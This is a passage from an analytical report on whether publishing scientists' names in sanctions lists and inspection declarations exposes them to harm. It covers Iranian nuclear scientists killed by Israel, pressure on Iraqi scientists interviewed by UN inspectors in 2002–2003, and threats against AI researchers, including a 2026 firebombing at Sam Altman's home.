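Sedighi Saber is the only man who was killed soon after being listed. The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that Washington sanctioned him on 12 May 2025 and gives his post as head of SPND's Shahid Karimi Group. Israel first struck at him 32 days later and killed him 11 days after that. A *Times of Israel* report in the Airwars archive also mentions the previous month's sanctions.

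The designation probably did not lead Israel to him, though the sequence looks suspicious. Israel had reportedly made its final selection of targets in November 2024, half a year before the designation, and he was presumably already on its list, since it struck his flat on the first night of the war. His name had also been public since at least April 2012, when the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, in a passage that the Institute quotes, identified him as the man who had handled the computer analysis of a neutron initiator test.

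The fact sheet confirmed which post he held in 2025, which a planner might value. But it is more likely that American and Israeli officials were drawing on similar intelligence. The United States designated two other SPND officials the same day, and neither is among the nineteen dead the Institute identified.

### Fakhrizadeh's public naming

No Iranian scientist had more publicity than Fakhrizadeh, who had been almost unknown even in Iran until the sanctions, according to The Iran Primer (2020). The IAEA wanted to question him about the Physics Research Centre, a military-linked institute he had once run. Iran refused for years, saying he was an academic at Imam Hussein University. American intelligence thought the university post was a cover.

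The Council then made the refusal public in Resolution 1747's annex, which described Fakhrizadeh as a senior Defence Ministry scientist whom the IAEA had asked to interview, "but Iran has refused". By not letting inspectors question him in private, Iran had helped to make him conspicuous. The European Union listed him a month later and the United States did so on 8 July 2008, according to Iran Watch's *Mohsen Fakhrizadeh*.

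Iran continued to hide Fakhrizadeh. In February 2016 President Hassan Rouhani gave him a medal for his part in the 2015 nuclear deal in a separate room with no audience, while the other negotiators received theirs together. Iran released photographs of the ceremony only after his death. In April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented documents from the stolen nuclear archive on television, showed Fakhrizadeh's picture and told viewers, "Remember that name". A year later an American official briefing reporters likened him to "some evil version of Robert Oppenheimer" (U.S. State Department transcript, *Senior Administration Officials on Iran*, 2019).

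Mossad does not seem to have learned who Fakhrizadeh was from any of this. Israel Hayom's *Mohsen Fakhrizadeh*, a collection of the newspaper's articles, summarises a *New York Times* investigation which found that Israel had wanted him dead for 14 years. Fourteen years before his killing was 2006, the year before the UN listing. The investigation also found that Mossad had planned to kill him in Tehran in 2009 but called it off because the plot had been compromised. The 2018 presentation was Israel's own, so Israel is unlikely to have learned anything from it.

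Publicity might still have made it less politically damaging to kill Fakhrizadeh, because after Netanyahu's broadcast much of the world knew him as the head of a bomb programme. That would raise *a*, the change in the chance of harm, rather than *n*, but this is only a guess.

### What the overlap can show

People who matter to a weapons programme are more likely both to be sanctioned and to attract an assassin, so a raw comparison exaggerates the effect of a list. In 2019, 2020 and 2025 the United States named 21 different people over their links to SPND or the earlier Amad Plan. Six of them, or 29 percent, died in June 2025. SPND had employed as many as 1,500 people, according to the State Department. Four of the eleven men on the IDF's list had never been under sanctions, and those four were about 0.3 percent of everyone else. On these rough figures, the people the United States had named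 died at about a hundred times the rate of the others.

But American officials had picked the 21 for their senior posts, rare skills or history in Amad, and Israeli analysts were looking for much the same things. A fair test would compare listed and unlisted people of equal importance. The Institute's biographies contain one such pair. Israel killed Sedighi Saber, who ran an SPND explosives group and was on the American list. It also killed Bakouei, who was not on the list but who, according to unnamed officials, had run an SPND explosives group until recently.

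The UN list fits the theory even less well. By January 2012 the Security Council had named the manager of the Natanz enrichment plant, the head of its pilot plant and its construction manager. The attackers instead killed Ahmadi Roshan, a supervisor there whom the Council had never mentioned. His superiors may have had better bodyguards, but attackers choosing targets from the UN list would not have found his name. The 2007 annex also names General Qasem Soleimani, whom an American drone killed in 2020, but nobody supposes that the United States identified him from it.

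In at least some cases, the names went from Israel to the public list rather than the reverse. When the State Department announced its 2019 sanctions, it said that the nuclear archive had "revealed the names of some of the individuals sanctioned today". Israel already had the archive, so it knew those names before Washington published them.

Public designation does harm people, as intended. The officials who briefed reporters in 2019 wanted to make the scientists "radioactive internationally", so that they would struggle to travel, attend conferences or work at foreign universities, and younger Iranians would stay away from SPND. When a reporter asked how someone could get off the list, one official would say only that there was a "very, very high bar".

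### Iran's accusations and the IAEA's replies

In September 2011, ten months after a bomb injured him, Abbasi-Davani argued at the IAEA's General Conference that public lists had led attackers to their victims. He was by then head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. Tobey (2020), in *Overview*, recounts his argument that UN and EU sanctions documents had contained the names and addresses of Alimohammadi, Shahriari and Rezaeinejad. He urged the agency to "clear its name".

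The claim is wrong about the UN list. None of the three men is on it, and the UN Security Council's *The List established and maintained pursuant to Security Council res. 1737 (2006)* (2025) gives an address for only one of its 43 individuals, a bank chairman. Abbasi-Davani was on the list, but he gave a different explanation for the attack on him. He said in Vienna that British intelligence had followed him for six years before handing the job of killing him to the Israelis, according to *Iranians Finger Mole In Nuclear Scientist Murders* (Schone and Cole, 2011). That surveillance would have begun by 2005, well before the Council named him.

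That year, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, said Iran's investigations had shown that the IAEA gave the names to Israel, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Ahmadinejad accuses IAEA of releasing list of Iranian scientists*. In 2021, out of office, he instead blamed a "corrupt gang" inside Iranian intelligence, led by the head of its Israel department, and said the gang should answer for its part in the killings.

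In November 2011 Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote to the agency's director general that publishing scientists' names had made them targets and broken the agency's rules. *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011) reports that the IAEA declined to comment. The report Soltanieh complained about came out after three of the killings, and the one man it named had already been on the UN list for four years.

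Iran has a better argument in the cases of two men who died in 2025. Diplomats told the Associated Press in December 2011 that Iran had identified Hashemitabar to the IAEA. In spring 2012, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* named Sedighi Saber and reported that the agency knew his identity. In both cases a name known to the IAEA reached the press, which is roughly what a covered person would fear. But the German newspaper attributed its information to intelligence services, and both men lived another thirteen years.

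The accusations returned on 10 June 2025, three days before the war. Iran's Fars news agency quoted an intelligence source who said captured Israeli documents showed the IAEA passing scientists' names to Israel, according to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had accused Iran the day before of obtaining confidential agency documents. Iran then published some of the Israeli documents. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reports that they were mainly the personal correspondence of Israel's envoy to the agency and that none appeared to deal directly with Grossi.

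*Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths* (Singh, 2025) reports that after the war Iran's consul general in Mumbai told journalists that IAEA staff had systematically leaked scientists' addresses. Iran's formal protests were more careful. The IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reproduces four letters that Mohammad Eslami, Abbasi-Davani's successor at the Atomic Energy Organization, sent to Grossi between 13 and 22 June. Eslami accuses the agency of negligence, inaction and complicity, and mentions the dead scientists, but he does not allege that anyone leaked their names, although the letters were an obvious place to present any proof of a leak.

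The IAEA's silence in 2011 is weak evidence for or against a leak. To prove that no employee ever passed on a name, an inspectorate would have to open its files and account for everyone who had read them. Any body that holds a declaration naming individuals will be accused of leaking names whenever one of those people dies violently, whether or not it has leaked anything.

### Other ways to find a scientist

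Iran's investigators looked for informants. After Rezaeinejad's death they suspected one of his colleagues, who had links to "unreliable elements", according to an intelligence report that Schone and Cole describe. In 2017 an Iranian court sentenced Ahmadreza Djalali, a Swedish-Iranian specialist in disaster medicine, to death for allegedly giving Mossad details of thirty key figures. He denies it and says Iran punished him for refusing to spy for it. A government that believed the names had come from Vienna would have had less reason to look for traitors at home, although it could suspect both.

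The nuclear archive is better evidence, since outsiders have examined it. According to the archive, Asgari attended a meeting of the programme's top technical committee in 2000, and Motalebizadeh and Borji attended another meeting in August 2003. It also contains a photograph of Tehranchi at a test. Mossad gave documents to the IAEA in mid-2018, according to The Jerusalem Post, so in this case the information went from Israel to the inspectors.

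Attackers could have used scientific journals to begin identifying the men who were on no sanctions list. Minouchehr and Zolfaghari had written about neutron transport with Shahriari, who was killed in November 2010, and Feghhi had published with him in 2007 and 2008. A search for Shahriari's co-authors would have found three of the four unlisted men who died in 2025. The UN listed Abbasi-Davani in 2007, but he was also a public figure who had sat in parliament and run for president, and Iran gave him a national award for professors the same year he was listed.

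The IDF credited the strikes to "precise intelligence" from its own Intelligence Directorate. It would probably have said this whether or not it was true, but all the other evidence supports it. For each of the eight listed men, there is some sign that Israel knew of him, or could easily have known, before the relevant list came out. None of the eight is therefore a clear case of a list exposing someone. Even if the cases were independent, zero in eight would be compatible at the usual 95 percent level with a true chance as high as 31 percent, and they are not independent, because several rest on the same archive. A value of *n* around 0.05 seems reasonable for a prominent scientist facing a first-rate intelligence service, but the evidence is too limited for a precise estimate.

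That figure does not apply to a treaty. A host state declaring its staff by name would use its own payroll, so it could expose an engineer whom no foreign intelligence service had noticed. An attacker without Israel's resources would also learn more than Israel from such a declaration, and perhaps even from a public sanctions list.

A name may also be the least useful part of an entry. Tobey, writing first in 2012, gives the example of Werner Heisenberg, the German physicist who the Allies feared was building Hitler an atomic bomb. Every physicist knew Heisenberg's name, and several on the American bomb project had studied with or under him, but the Americans did not know what he was working on or where to find him. In December 1944 they sent an officer, Moe Berg, to hear him lecture in Zurich, with a pistol and orders to shoot him if the German bomb seemed close. Heisenberg gave no sign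 that it was, and Berg left him alone.

The colleagues who knew Heisenberg tended to overestimate his role. An accurate account of his work might have made him safer, because the German project was going badly, but such an account would have got a more successful scientist killed. Tobey thinks choosing victims effectively takes detailed knowledge of a programme's daily problems, including whose skills it will need next. Even a role-level declaration could supply some of that knowledge.

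### A reason or a pretext to withhold names

Tobey's main argument about inspections is that killing scientists can hinder them. He says that learning the names and duties of key scientists is a fundamental part of how the IAEA checks a nuclear programme. If those scientists are being killed, their government can refuse to identify them, "whether out of genuine belief, or simply as a pretext". Inspectors who cannot speak to the right people lose about half the information they need to understand the programme. He also warns that a government might use the killings to justify ending cooperation altogether.

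Iran's parliament reacted much as he had predicted. Two days after Fakhrizadeh's death in November 2020, all its members signed a call to end UN inspections and took up a bill to do so.

The record since June 2025 is less clear. IAEA inspectors stayed in Iran throughout the twelve-day war, and Grossi wrote to the foreign minister proposing that they resume work, according to the IAEA. They had last checked Iran's stock of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent a few days before the bombing. Iran has since kept them out of the bombed facilities. In a confidential report seen by the AP, the agency said it could not verify the size of the stockpile there or whether enrichment had stopped. Early in the 2026 war, Grossi told his board that Iran's nuclear regulator was not answering the agency's emergency centre, according to World Nuclear News.

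These events support Tobey's broader warning that attacks give a state grounds to stop cooperating. They are much weaker evidence about names, because Iran has mainly withheld access to buildings and uranium, and the killings are only one of its complaints. Eslami demanded in August 2025 that the IAEA condemn the killings, according to Iran International. But Iranian officials have also blamed the agency for giving Israel a justification for the bombing, which began the day after the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, as L'Orient Today notes. The vote, the bombing and the killings all happened within the same fortnight, so nobody can tell which of them led Iran to withhold access from inspectors.

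Iran had refused the interview with Fakhrizadeh by March 2007, almost three years before the first of the bombings. Fear of assassins cannot explain that refusal, which makes later appeals to safety look more like a pretext. But by December 2011, when Iran would not let inspectors question Hashemitabar, somebody had killed three of its scientists and wounded a fourth, so the fear could have been real.

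The United States continued to publish names, issuing its own designations to support the UN sanctions on Iran that returned in September 2025. According to Iran Watch's *Fact Sheet*, these included a man whom SPND had recently appointed to run one of its research groups. The restored UN list still named Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi-Davani, who were both dead.

### Iran's publication of Israeli names

Tobey also thought that killings might provoke retaliation in kind. On 24 September 2025 Iran's intelligence minister, Esmaeil Khatib, appeared on state television with what he said were stolen Israeli files. According to Iran International (2025), he claimed to have identified 189 Israeli nuclear scientists and senior officials, and the programme showed names and identity cards. Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog* reports that he also claimed to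 know their addresses and professional ties.

It is unclear how much of this is true. Israel did not immediately comment, and Ynet's *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files* says nobody could verify the claims independently. But Iran probably did steal some material. Grossi had said in June that it "seems to refer" to Israel's Soreq Nuclear Research Center, and the AP called his statement the first acknowledgment of the theft outside Tehran.

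Two months after the broadcast, on the anniversary of Fakhrizadeh's death, an Iranian-linked network called Handala said it had left flowers in the car of a senior Israeli nuclear scientist. The note with the flowers hinted at a bomb. Fars published what it said was the scientist's name, according to Israel Hayom.

Mossad kept its target list secret until it was ready to use it, whereas Iran published its own. Publication warns the people named, who can move house or ask for guards, but it also gives their details to anyone with a grudge, including people who could never have found them alone. It frightens those named even if nobody acts. If Khatib's files are genuine, Iran stole these names from Israel rather than getting them through a treaty or an inspectorate.

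## Pressure on Iraqi scientists interviewed by UN inspectors

A government already knows who its weapons scientists are, but when inspectors ask to question particular scientists, it learns which ones interest them and may go to great lengths to control what those scientists say. In the winter before the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003, UN inspectors asked dozens of Iraqi specialists to talk to them alone, and most refused.

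### Interviews with minders, 1991 to 1998

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), the rest. In a 1999 report to the United Nations, UNSCOM described interviews with weapons staff as one of its five main forms of work.

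Iraqi officials often sat in on UN inspectors' interviews with scientists. In *Iraq*, a background report for the US Congress, Squassoni (2003) counts these "minders" among the major problems of the period. Inspectors sometimes questioned 25 people at once, according to a *Guardian* report carried by the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*. In a group that size, the minder and the other scientists could hear whether someone was departing from the official account. Rihab Taha, who was thought to lead the biological weapons programme, often burst into tears or shouted at inspectors. For six years, Iraq coached its staff to give a false story about some missile launchers, dropping it only in 1997.

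Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA for most of the 1990s, led the later inspections. In *THE SECURITY COUNCIL, 27 JANUARY 2003*, Blix (2003) recalled cases in which official minders had interrupted and clearly intimidated the person answering.

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, gave inspectors some of their best information about the weapons programmes after he defected to Jordan in 1995. Iraq later lured him home, where he was killed. Because Kamel belonged to the ruling family, his case is weak evidence of how the government would have treated a laboratory chemist. But any chemist thinking of talking to foreigners would probably have remembered what happened to him.

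UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. By then they had learned the names of more than 3,500 people connected with Iraq's old weapons programmes, from interviews, documents and other sources.

### What Resolution 1441 demanded

In November 2002, with the United States threatening war, the Security Council gave Iraq a last chance to cooperate and tried to remove Iraqi minders from interviews. Resolution 1441, printed in full in the United Nations' *SECURITY COUNCIL HOLDS IRAQ IN ‘MATERIAL BREACH’ OF DISARMAMENT OBLIGATIONS* (2002), entitled inspectors to the names of all current and former staff of Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and ballistic missile programmes and of the research and production sites connected with them. It set no threshold of rank or skill, so it covered even a technician who had left in 1985.

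The IAEA and UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), could question anyone in private, wherever and however they chose, without Iraqi officials present. They could also hold interviews abroad and help the interviewee's family travel too. The UN Security Council invited other governments to suggest people to interview, so a request to see a particular scientist might have started with a foreign intelligence service.

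Diplomats told *The Guardian* that if Iraq refused to identify its experts or hand them over for questioning, this could provide the final justification for war. A scientist who said the wrong thing might also help bring on an invasion, so the government had a strong reason to supervise what scientists said.

The Council forbade Iraq to threaten or harm UN and IAEA staff, but did not extend this rule to Iraqis who spoke to them. The only protection it offered scientists was the chance to leave the country. Under a letter annexed to the resolution, Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, which supplied the minders, would also provide escorts to help inspectors communicate with the people they wanted to interview, so a scientist could hardly receive an invitation without the government knowing.

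### The lists Iraq supplied

Blix asked for the names on 12 December 2002. Iraq delivered more than 500 on 28 December, according to that day's UN press statement on the IAEA (2002) website. UNMOVIC's share was 393 names: 117 in the chemical field, 120 in the biological field and 156 in missiles.

Blix (2003), in *NOTES FOR BRIEFING THE SECURITY COUNCIL*, called Iraq's list of personnel "an inadequate response". It left out people Iraq had named in its own earlier declarations and many whom UNSCOM had interviewed. The list covered about one in nine of the people UNSCOM had known about. When Blix complained in Baghdad in January, Iraq added some 80 names.

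Iraqi officials called the UN inspectors' request a spying operation. Blix replied with two reasons for it. People who had worked in the programmes might fill gaps where Iraq said it had no documents left. And if inspectors could confirm that former weapons staff now had civilian jobs, this would support Iraq's claim that the programmes had ended.

The IAEA eventually obtained a better list, with the names and current workplaces of 430 key technical staff from the old nuclear programme. In its final report, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the war, the agency judged that the list covered the great majority of the essential people. Adding workplaces makes a list of names much more useful to inspectors, but it would also help an assassin find the people on it.

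In February Iraq began to supply narrower lists. It said it had destroyed many of its banned weapons in the summer of 1991 without UN supervision, but it could not prove how many. On 12 February it named 83 people who had taken part in destroying the chemical weapons. Blix (2003), in *BRIEFING OF THE SECURITY COUNCIL, 14 FEBRUARY 2003*, welcomed the list because inspectors could ask those people about a specific event, and he hoped for a similar one on biological weapons. Three weeks later he told the Council that if the government still knew exactly who had taken part, it must also have records of what they had destroyed.

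By the end of the inspections, Iraq had handed over 31 lists, five of which named people who had handled or destroyed banned material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Some of those people had helped destroy anthrax, one of the most important unresolved issues, but the inspectors had to leave before they could interview them.

### The interviews, December 2002 to March 2003

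Interviews resumed in late December, when an IAEA team questioned an expert at Baghdad Technical University. UN News' *UN resumes interviews of scientists on Iraqi arms programme* reports that the team used a private office picked at random, with no cameras or recorders, but the scientist asked for an Iraqi witness. A few days later the agency interviewed a metallurgist about aluminium tubes. The inspectors' spokesman in Baghdad, Hiro Ueki, published the man's name and then had to clarify that he had played no part in the old nuclear programme and that the interview did not mean Iraq had a new one.

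UNMOVIC made no progress in securing private interviews in January. On 25 January, two more people refused to talk without a witness. The same day, an IAEA team flew north to interview someone in private, with officials of Iraq's monitoring directorate on board the helicopter. The person declined to be interviewed alone, so the team held the interview with one of those officials in the room, according to the IAEA (2003).

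On 27 January Blix told the Security Council that UNMOVIC had asked 11 people for private interviews and that all had insisted on having an official present or on meeting at the directorate. The IAEA's (2003) version of the next day's press statement gives the number of requests as 16, while UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* gives it as 13. It was undisputed that no private interviews had taken place.

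In early February, a biological scientist and a missile expert also kept their appointments but would not accept the terms, according to UN News' *As UN inspections continue, proposed interviews with 2 more Iraqis fall through* (2003). The IAEA (2003) reported that another person arrived with a companion and wanted him to stay.

Just before Blix returned to Baghdad for talks on 8 and 9 February, three people who had refused interviews on UNMOVIC's terms accepted them. Blix found these interviews informative. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews* reports that on one day that month, UNMOVIC questioned a senior scientist for about four hours and a missile expert for two and a half, while the IAEA interviewed a chemical engineer, all without witnesses. But on the evening of 13 February, a senior scientist came alone and still declined to be interviewed, according to the IAEA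 (2003).

| Date in 2003 | People UNMOVIC had asked | Private interviews on its terms |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 | 0 |
| 28 January | 16 (or 13) | 0 |
| Late February | 28 | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| 18 March, when inspectors left | 54 | 14 |

Inspectors had held ten interviews by 7 March, seven of them in the previous week, when Iraq was also destroying missiles and offering new documents in the hope of avoiding an invasion. Blix told the Council, in an UNMOVIC statement, that the Iraqi side now seemed to be encouraging interviewees not to ask for minders or tape recorders.

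The IAEA interviewed 17 people, choosing both the people and the places. At first they would not come without an Iraqi observer. Later they agreed to come alone if they could tape the conversation, and in the end two accepted an interview without an observer or a tape recorder. Squassoni counts more than nine "private" interviews by the agency in February alone, but she includes some with a tape recorder in the room. UNMOVIC did not count such taped interviews, so the two bodies' totals are hard to compare.

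### Why scientists wanted a witness

Blix suggested that the people he invited to interviews wanted proof that they had said nothing the authorities would not have wanted them to say. This explains the record well. If a chemist spends two hours alone with inspectors and they search the right warehouse the following week, she cannot show that she told them nothing about it, even if she did not. A minder's word or a tape could support her account. UNMOVIC objected to both because it thought that testimony given with no third party and no recording would be the most credible, but this left her without a defence at home.

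An innocent person needed that defence as much as a guilty one, so inspectors could learn very little from a refusal about whether someone had a secret. A tape would also have protected interviewees, perhaps including the metallurgist whose name Ueki published, against inspectors who misunderstood or misreported them.

UNMOVIC asked for people one or two at a time, so the Iraqi government knew exactly whom the inspectors considered worth questioning. Its spokesman then told the press how long some of the interviews had lasted. American officials had suggested summoning scientists in large groups so that Iraq could not tell which of them interested the inspectors. David Albright, an American nuclear expert who had been an inspector in Iraq in 1996, wondered how that would work with only one soundproof room free of listening devices.

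The timing of the refusals suggests that the government had a large say in them. In February, Iraq, not the three scientists themselves, informed UNMOVIC that they had "changed their minds", according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). Acceptances rose again when the government wanted to look cooperative. If officials could deliver consent when it suited them, they could presumably also have withheld it in January. This is good evidence of control, but it does not show how officials exercised it.

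### How good is the evidence of threats?

The most direct allegations were hard to check. An Iraqi engineer who had defected told ABC News, in an undisclosed European country, that many scientists wanted to help the UN but were terrified. He said officials had threatened to go after the families of anyone who left Iraq to meet inspectors. UN sources told the network that one scientist shook with fear for an hour at a meeting that week. The engineer was close to several of the scientists, but he was anonymous and had broken with the regime. The UN sources' account is stronger because it apparently came from the inspectors' side.

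In February 2003 the British government published a report saying that Iraq had made all its scientists and key workers list their relatives. It added that interviewees knew what would happen to relatives still in Iraq if the interviewee seemed to have said too much. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* recounts that within days Channel 4 News reported accusations that the document contained material taken from published articles, including one by the academic Ibrahim al-Marashi. The copying is a reason to want a second source for the claim about relatives, though it does not make the claim false.

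American officials also spoke of reprisals, and the Bush administration cited that risk when it pressed for interviews outside Iraq. The administration was making the case for war at the time, and much of what it said about Iraq's weapons turned out to be wrong, so its statements about frightened scientists need independent support.

After the invasion, investigators who could question former officials freely found that Iraq's most talented people had lived with chronic fear, and that those who disobeyed risked their careers, their lives and their relatives. This confirms the defector's general picture. But nobody seems to have confirmed the list of relatives, or any specific threat made before a specific interview. Nobody seems to have reported that Iraq punished any of the fourteen people who spoke to UNMOVIC alone, though the government had little time to do so because it fell within weeks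 of most of those conversations.

Iraqi officials may not have needed to make specific threats. People already assumed that the state would punish disloyalty, so an official could put pressure on a scientist just by passing on the inspectors' invitation to an interview and asking whether the scientist wanted someone else present.

### The complaint against the inspectors

Iraqi officials claimed that the inspectors were the ones putting pressure on scientists. Their best-known witness was Faleh Hassan Hamza, who ran a factory that developed lasers for the military. Inspectors searched his house in January 2003 and took away thousands of documents to copy. Blix reported that inspectors had found some 3,000 pages in a home, many about using lasers to enrich uranium, and that home was almost certainly Hamza's.

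Hamza told reporters on 18 January that an American inspector had waited until the Iraqi official left the room for three minutes and then asked him, "Are you seeking an alternative?" He said she suggested that he could leave Iraq by taking his wife abroad for diabetes treatment. According to an AFP report in Dawn, he called this "mafia behaviour" and vowed never to leave, even if his government told him to.

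His account may be true. Resolution 1441 allowed inspectors to help a scientist and his family travel, and an inspector would have had to wait until the minder left to raise the subject safely. But offering medical care for a sick relative puts pressure on a man whose house has just been searched, whatever the intention. He also cannot prove to the minder afterwards that he said no.

Hamza publicly denounced the inspector in Baghdad two days after the search, while the government was watching for signs of disloyalty. He would have had good reason to give the same speech even if the offer had been vaguer than he described or had tempted him. Blix told the Security Council on 27 January that inspectors' questions did not serve intelligence purposes, though he would not defend every question they might have asked. Iraqi suspicions had some basis, since similar complaints about UNSCOM had partly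 proved true in the 1990s.

### Taking scientists abroad

The United States wanted UNMOVIC to use its power to fly scientists out of Iraq for interviews. Blix was reluctant and insisted that the scientists would have to consent. "We are not going to abduct anybody," he said, according to Time, "and we're not serving as a defection agency." Gulf News reported that Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, was willing to interview scientists abroad if the United States assured him that they could either get asylum or return safely.

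Squassoni reports that by the end of December Iraq had agreed to let weapons scientists leave if they wished. But by 10 January it had "effectively" ruled this out, according to *IRAQI SCIENTISTS STAYING PUT* (2003), a Military.com item that cites *The Washington Post*. Later that month Iraq promised to encourage people to accept interviews, and in February it confirmed that this included interviews abroad.

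Leaving Iraq for an interview would have been dangerous even for scientists who freely chose to go. Their departure would have suggested to the government that they might have something to disclose, and they might have left parents, siblings and cousins behind. The Security Council had provided for "family members" without specifying which relatives that included. A short trip would not have protected scientists who then had to return, so some observers thought that only permanent asylum could outweigh the fear of reprisals.

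Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, argued for offering Iraqi scientists US residency. He wrote in 2002 that UNSCOM could quickly have accounted for Iraq's weapons programmes if it had had 100 green cards to hand out. A bill in the US Senate, the Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003, would have provided visas for scientists from the programmes.

Green cards would have made it much safer for scientists to talk than anything UNMOVIC had to offer. But they would also have rewarded people for having something to tell. Scientists who truthfully said that the weapons no longer existed might have feared that this would not get them a visa. After the invasion, critics of the Bush administration questioned how accurate earlier defectors had been. An asylum offer would have worked better if it did not depend on what the person said, although UNMOVIC would then have had to resettle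 people who knew nothing useful.

No interviews took place abroad. The IAEA had settled the practical arrangements before it had to leave, and on 7 March Blix told the Security Council that he would soon begin asking people to leave Iraq for interviews, but all the inspectors had left the country by 18 March.

### Denials that turned out to be mostly true

The frightened scientists had much less to hide than the inspectors feared. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes, as Blix reported in the United Nations' *UN INSPECTORS FOUND NO EVIDENCE OF PROHIBITED WEAPONS PROGRAMMES* (2003). *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the report on the American weapons search that Duelfer later led, concludes that Saddam's government had no formal plan to revive the programmes after sanctions, although his lieutenants understood that he hoped to. UNMOVIC staff wrote in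 *Observations and Lessons Learned* that chemical weapons production had ended in 1991. Iraq did break the limits on missiles while inspectors were away.

At the time, the short December list looked like an attempt to conceal people who were still making weapons. In hindsight, Iraq may have been careless or grudging, or it may have been hiding details of the past. Omitting people already in UNSCOM's files could not have hidden them from the inspectors. An incomplete personnel declaration is a reason to ask questions, but in Iraq it was a poor guide to whether the state had weapons.

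Intimidating scientists also hurt the Iraqi government. Many scientists could have truthfully denied that they were still making banned weapons, but inspectors could not give those denials much weight because everyone knew the scientists were afraid. Blix told the Council in June 2003 that the regime had cast a shadow over the credibility of all the interviews. A state that has complied with an agreement therefore has its own reasons to let its experts speak freely, but it has to convince both the inspectors and the experts that it is sincere.

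The IAEA's experience suggests that imperfect interviews can still be useful. Only two of its 17 interviewees spoke alone and untaped, yet the agency said that most of the interviews had significantly helped it to understand Iraq's nuclear capabilities. It correctly concluded, drawing on 237 inspections as well as the interviews, that there was no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. When inspectors have access to physical evidence, it may be reasonable to let a scientist keep a tape in exchange for her cooperation. In AI research, where a small group might leave fewer traces, inspectors would depend more on what people told them.

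Iraq had no hidden arsenal, so nobody can tell whether fully private interviews would have exposed one. The 14 people who accepted may have been those with the least to reveal, or those the government trusted most. Iraq was also a dictatorship facing invasion, and the Security Council had imposed the inspections on it. UNMOVIC staff warned that many lessons learned under those conditions might not apply to later inspections. A government that had joined a treaty willingly might put less pressure on its scientists, though it would have the same power over them.

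Iraq's government had written the lists, so *q* was 1 but *n* was close to zero, and the lists probably did little to increase the danger that scientists faced from Baghdad. UNMOVIC's interview requests probably increased it more. They affected 54 people, while Iraq's first list alone had more than 500 names. Even if Iraq had declared nobody, UNMOVIC could have made many of the requests using UNSCOM's old files. A role-level declaration would not have removed the danger from these requests either, because inspectors would still have had to ask for individuals.

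### After the invasion

The fall of Saddam's government removed one source of danger to its scientists but created several others. According to a CIA account, American military and CIA teams searched separately for key people from the weapons programmes until Washington replaced the teams with a single organisation, the Iraq Survey Group. General Amir al-Saadi, to whom Blix had addressed his request for names, surrendered in April 2003. Rihab Taha surrendered the next month, and American forces held her until December 2005.

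The UN lists do not seem to have led the Americans to scientists such as al-Saadi and Taha, who were already famous. Before Iraq delivered its list, American officials believed that perhaps 100 scientists held the clues to the programmes, and several of the most important had been known since the 1990s. By the end of May 2003, the occupying forces had not asked UNMOVIC for any information or help.

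Unknown gunmen killed hundreds of Iraqi academics in the years that followed. The victims included doctors and humanities teachers as well as scientists. They died during a civil war in which people killed for sectarian, political and criminal reasons, and nothing appears to connect the killings with a declaration to inspectors. Some former weapons scientists may have been killed for their old work, but the general violence makes that very hard to establish.

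In December 2003 the US State Department also announced a scheme to employ the scientists in civilian work, with initial funding of about $2 million, partly to keep them from selling their skills abroad. Running such a scheme also requires a list of names, and being on a list of weapons experts could help a scientist who has lost a state salary.

UNMOVIC still held information supplied by the Iraqi government after that government fell. In its report on the spring of 2003, UNMOVIC asked to keep the staff who knew the database, including the "relevant persons in Iraq". The Iraqi officials who compiled lists of people knew which inspectors would read them, but could not have known who would govern those people a few months later.

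## Threats against AI researchers so far

There does not yet seem to be a well-documented case of someone killing an AI researcher because of their work. People in the field have faced a firebombing, travel restrictions and a growing number of threats, and some have received job offers with very high pay. The evidence ranges in quality from surveillance video to speculation by a state broadcaster.

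### The firebombing of April 2026

At 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate but injuring nobody. At about 5 a.m., a man began hitting the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) swore to this account and used footage from both places to identify the man as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas.

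The document listed names and addresses of people who appeared to be investors, or chief executives or board members of AI companies. It also called for killing such people and asked others to join in, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Moreno-Gama seems to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. If it included the addresses, other people already had his target list when the police took his copy.

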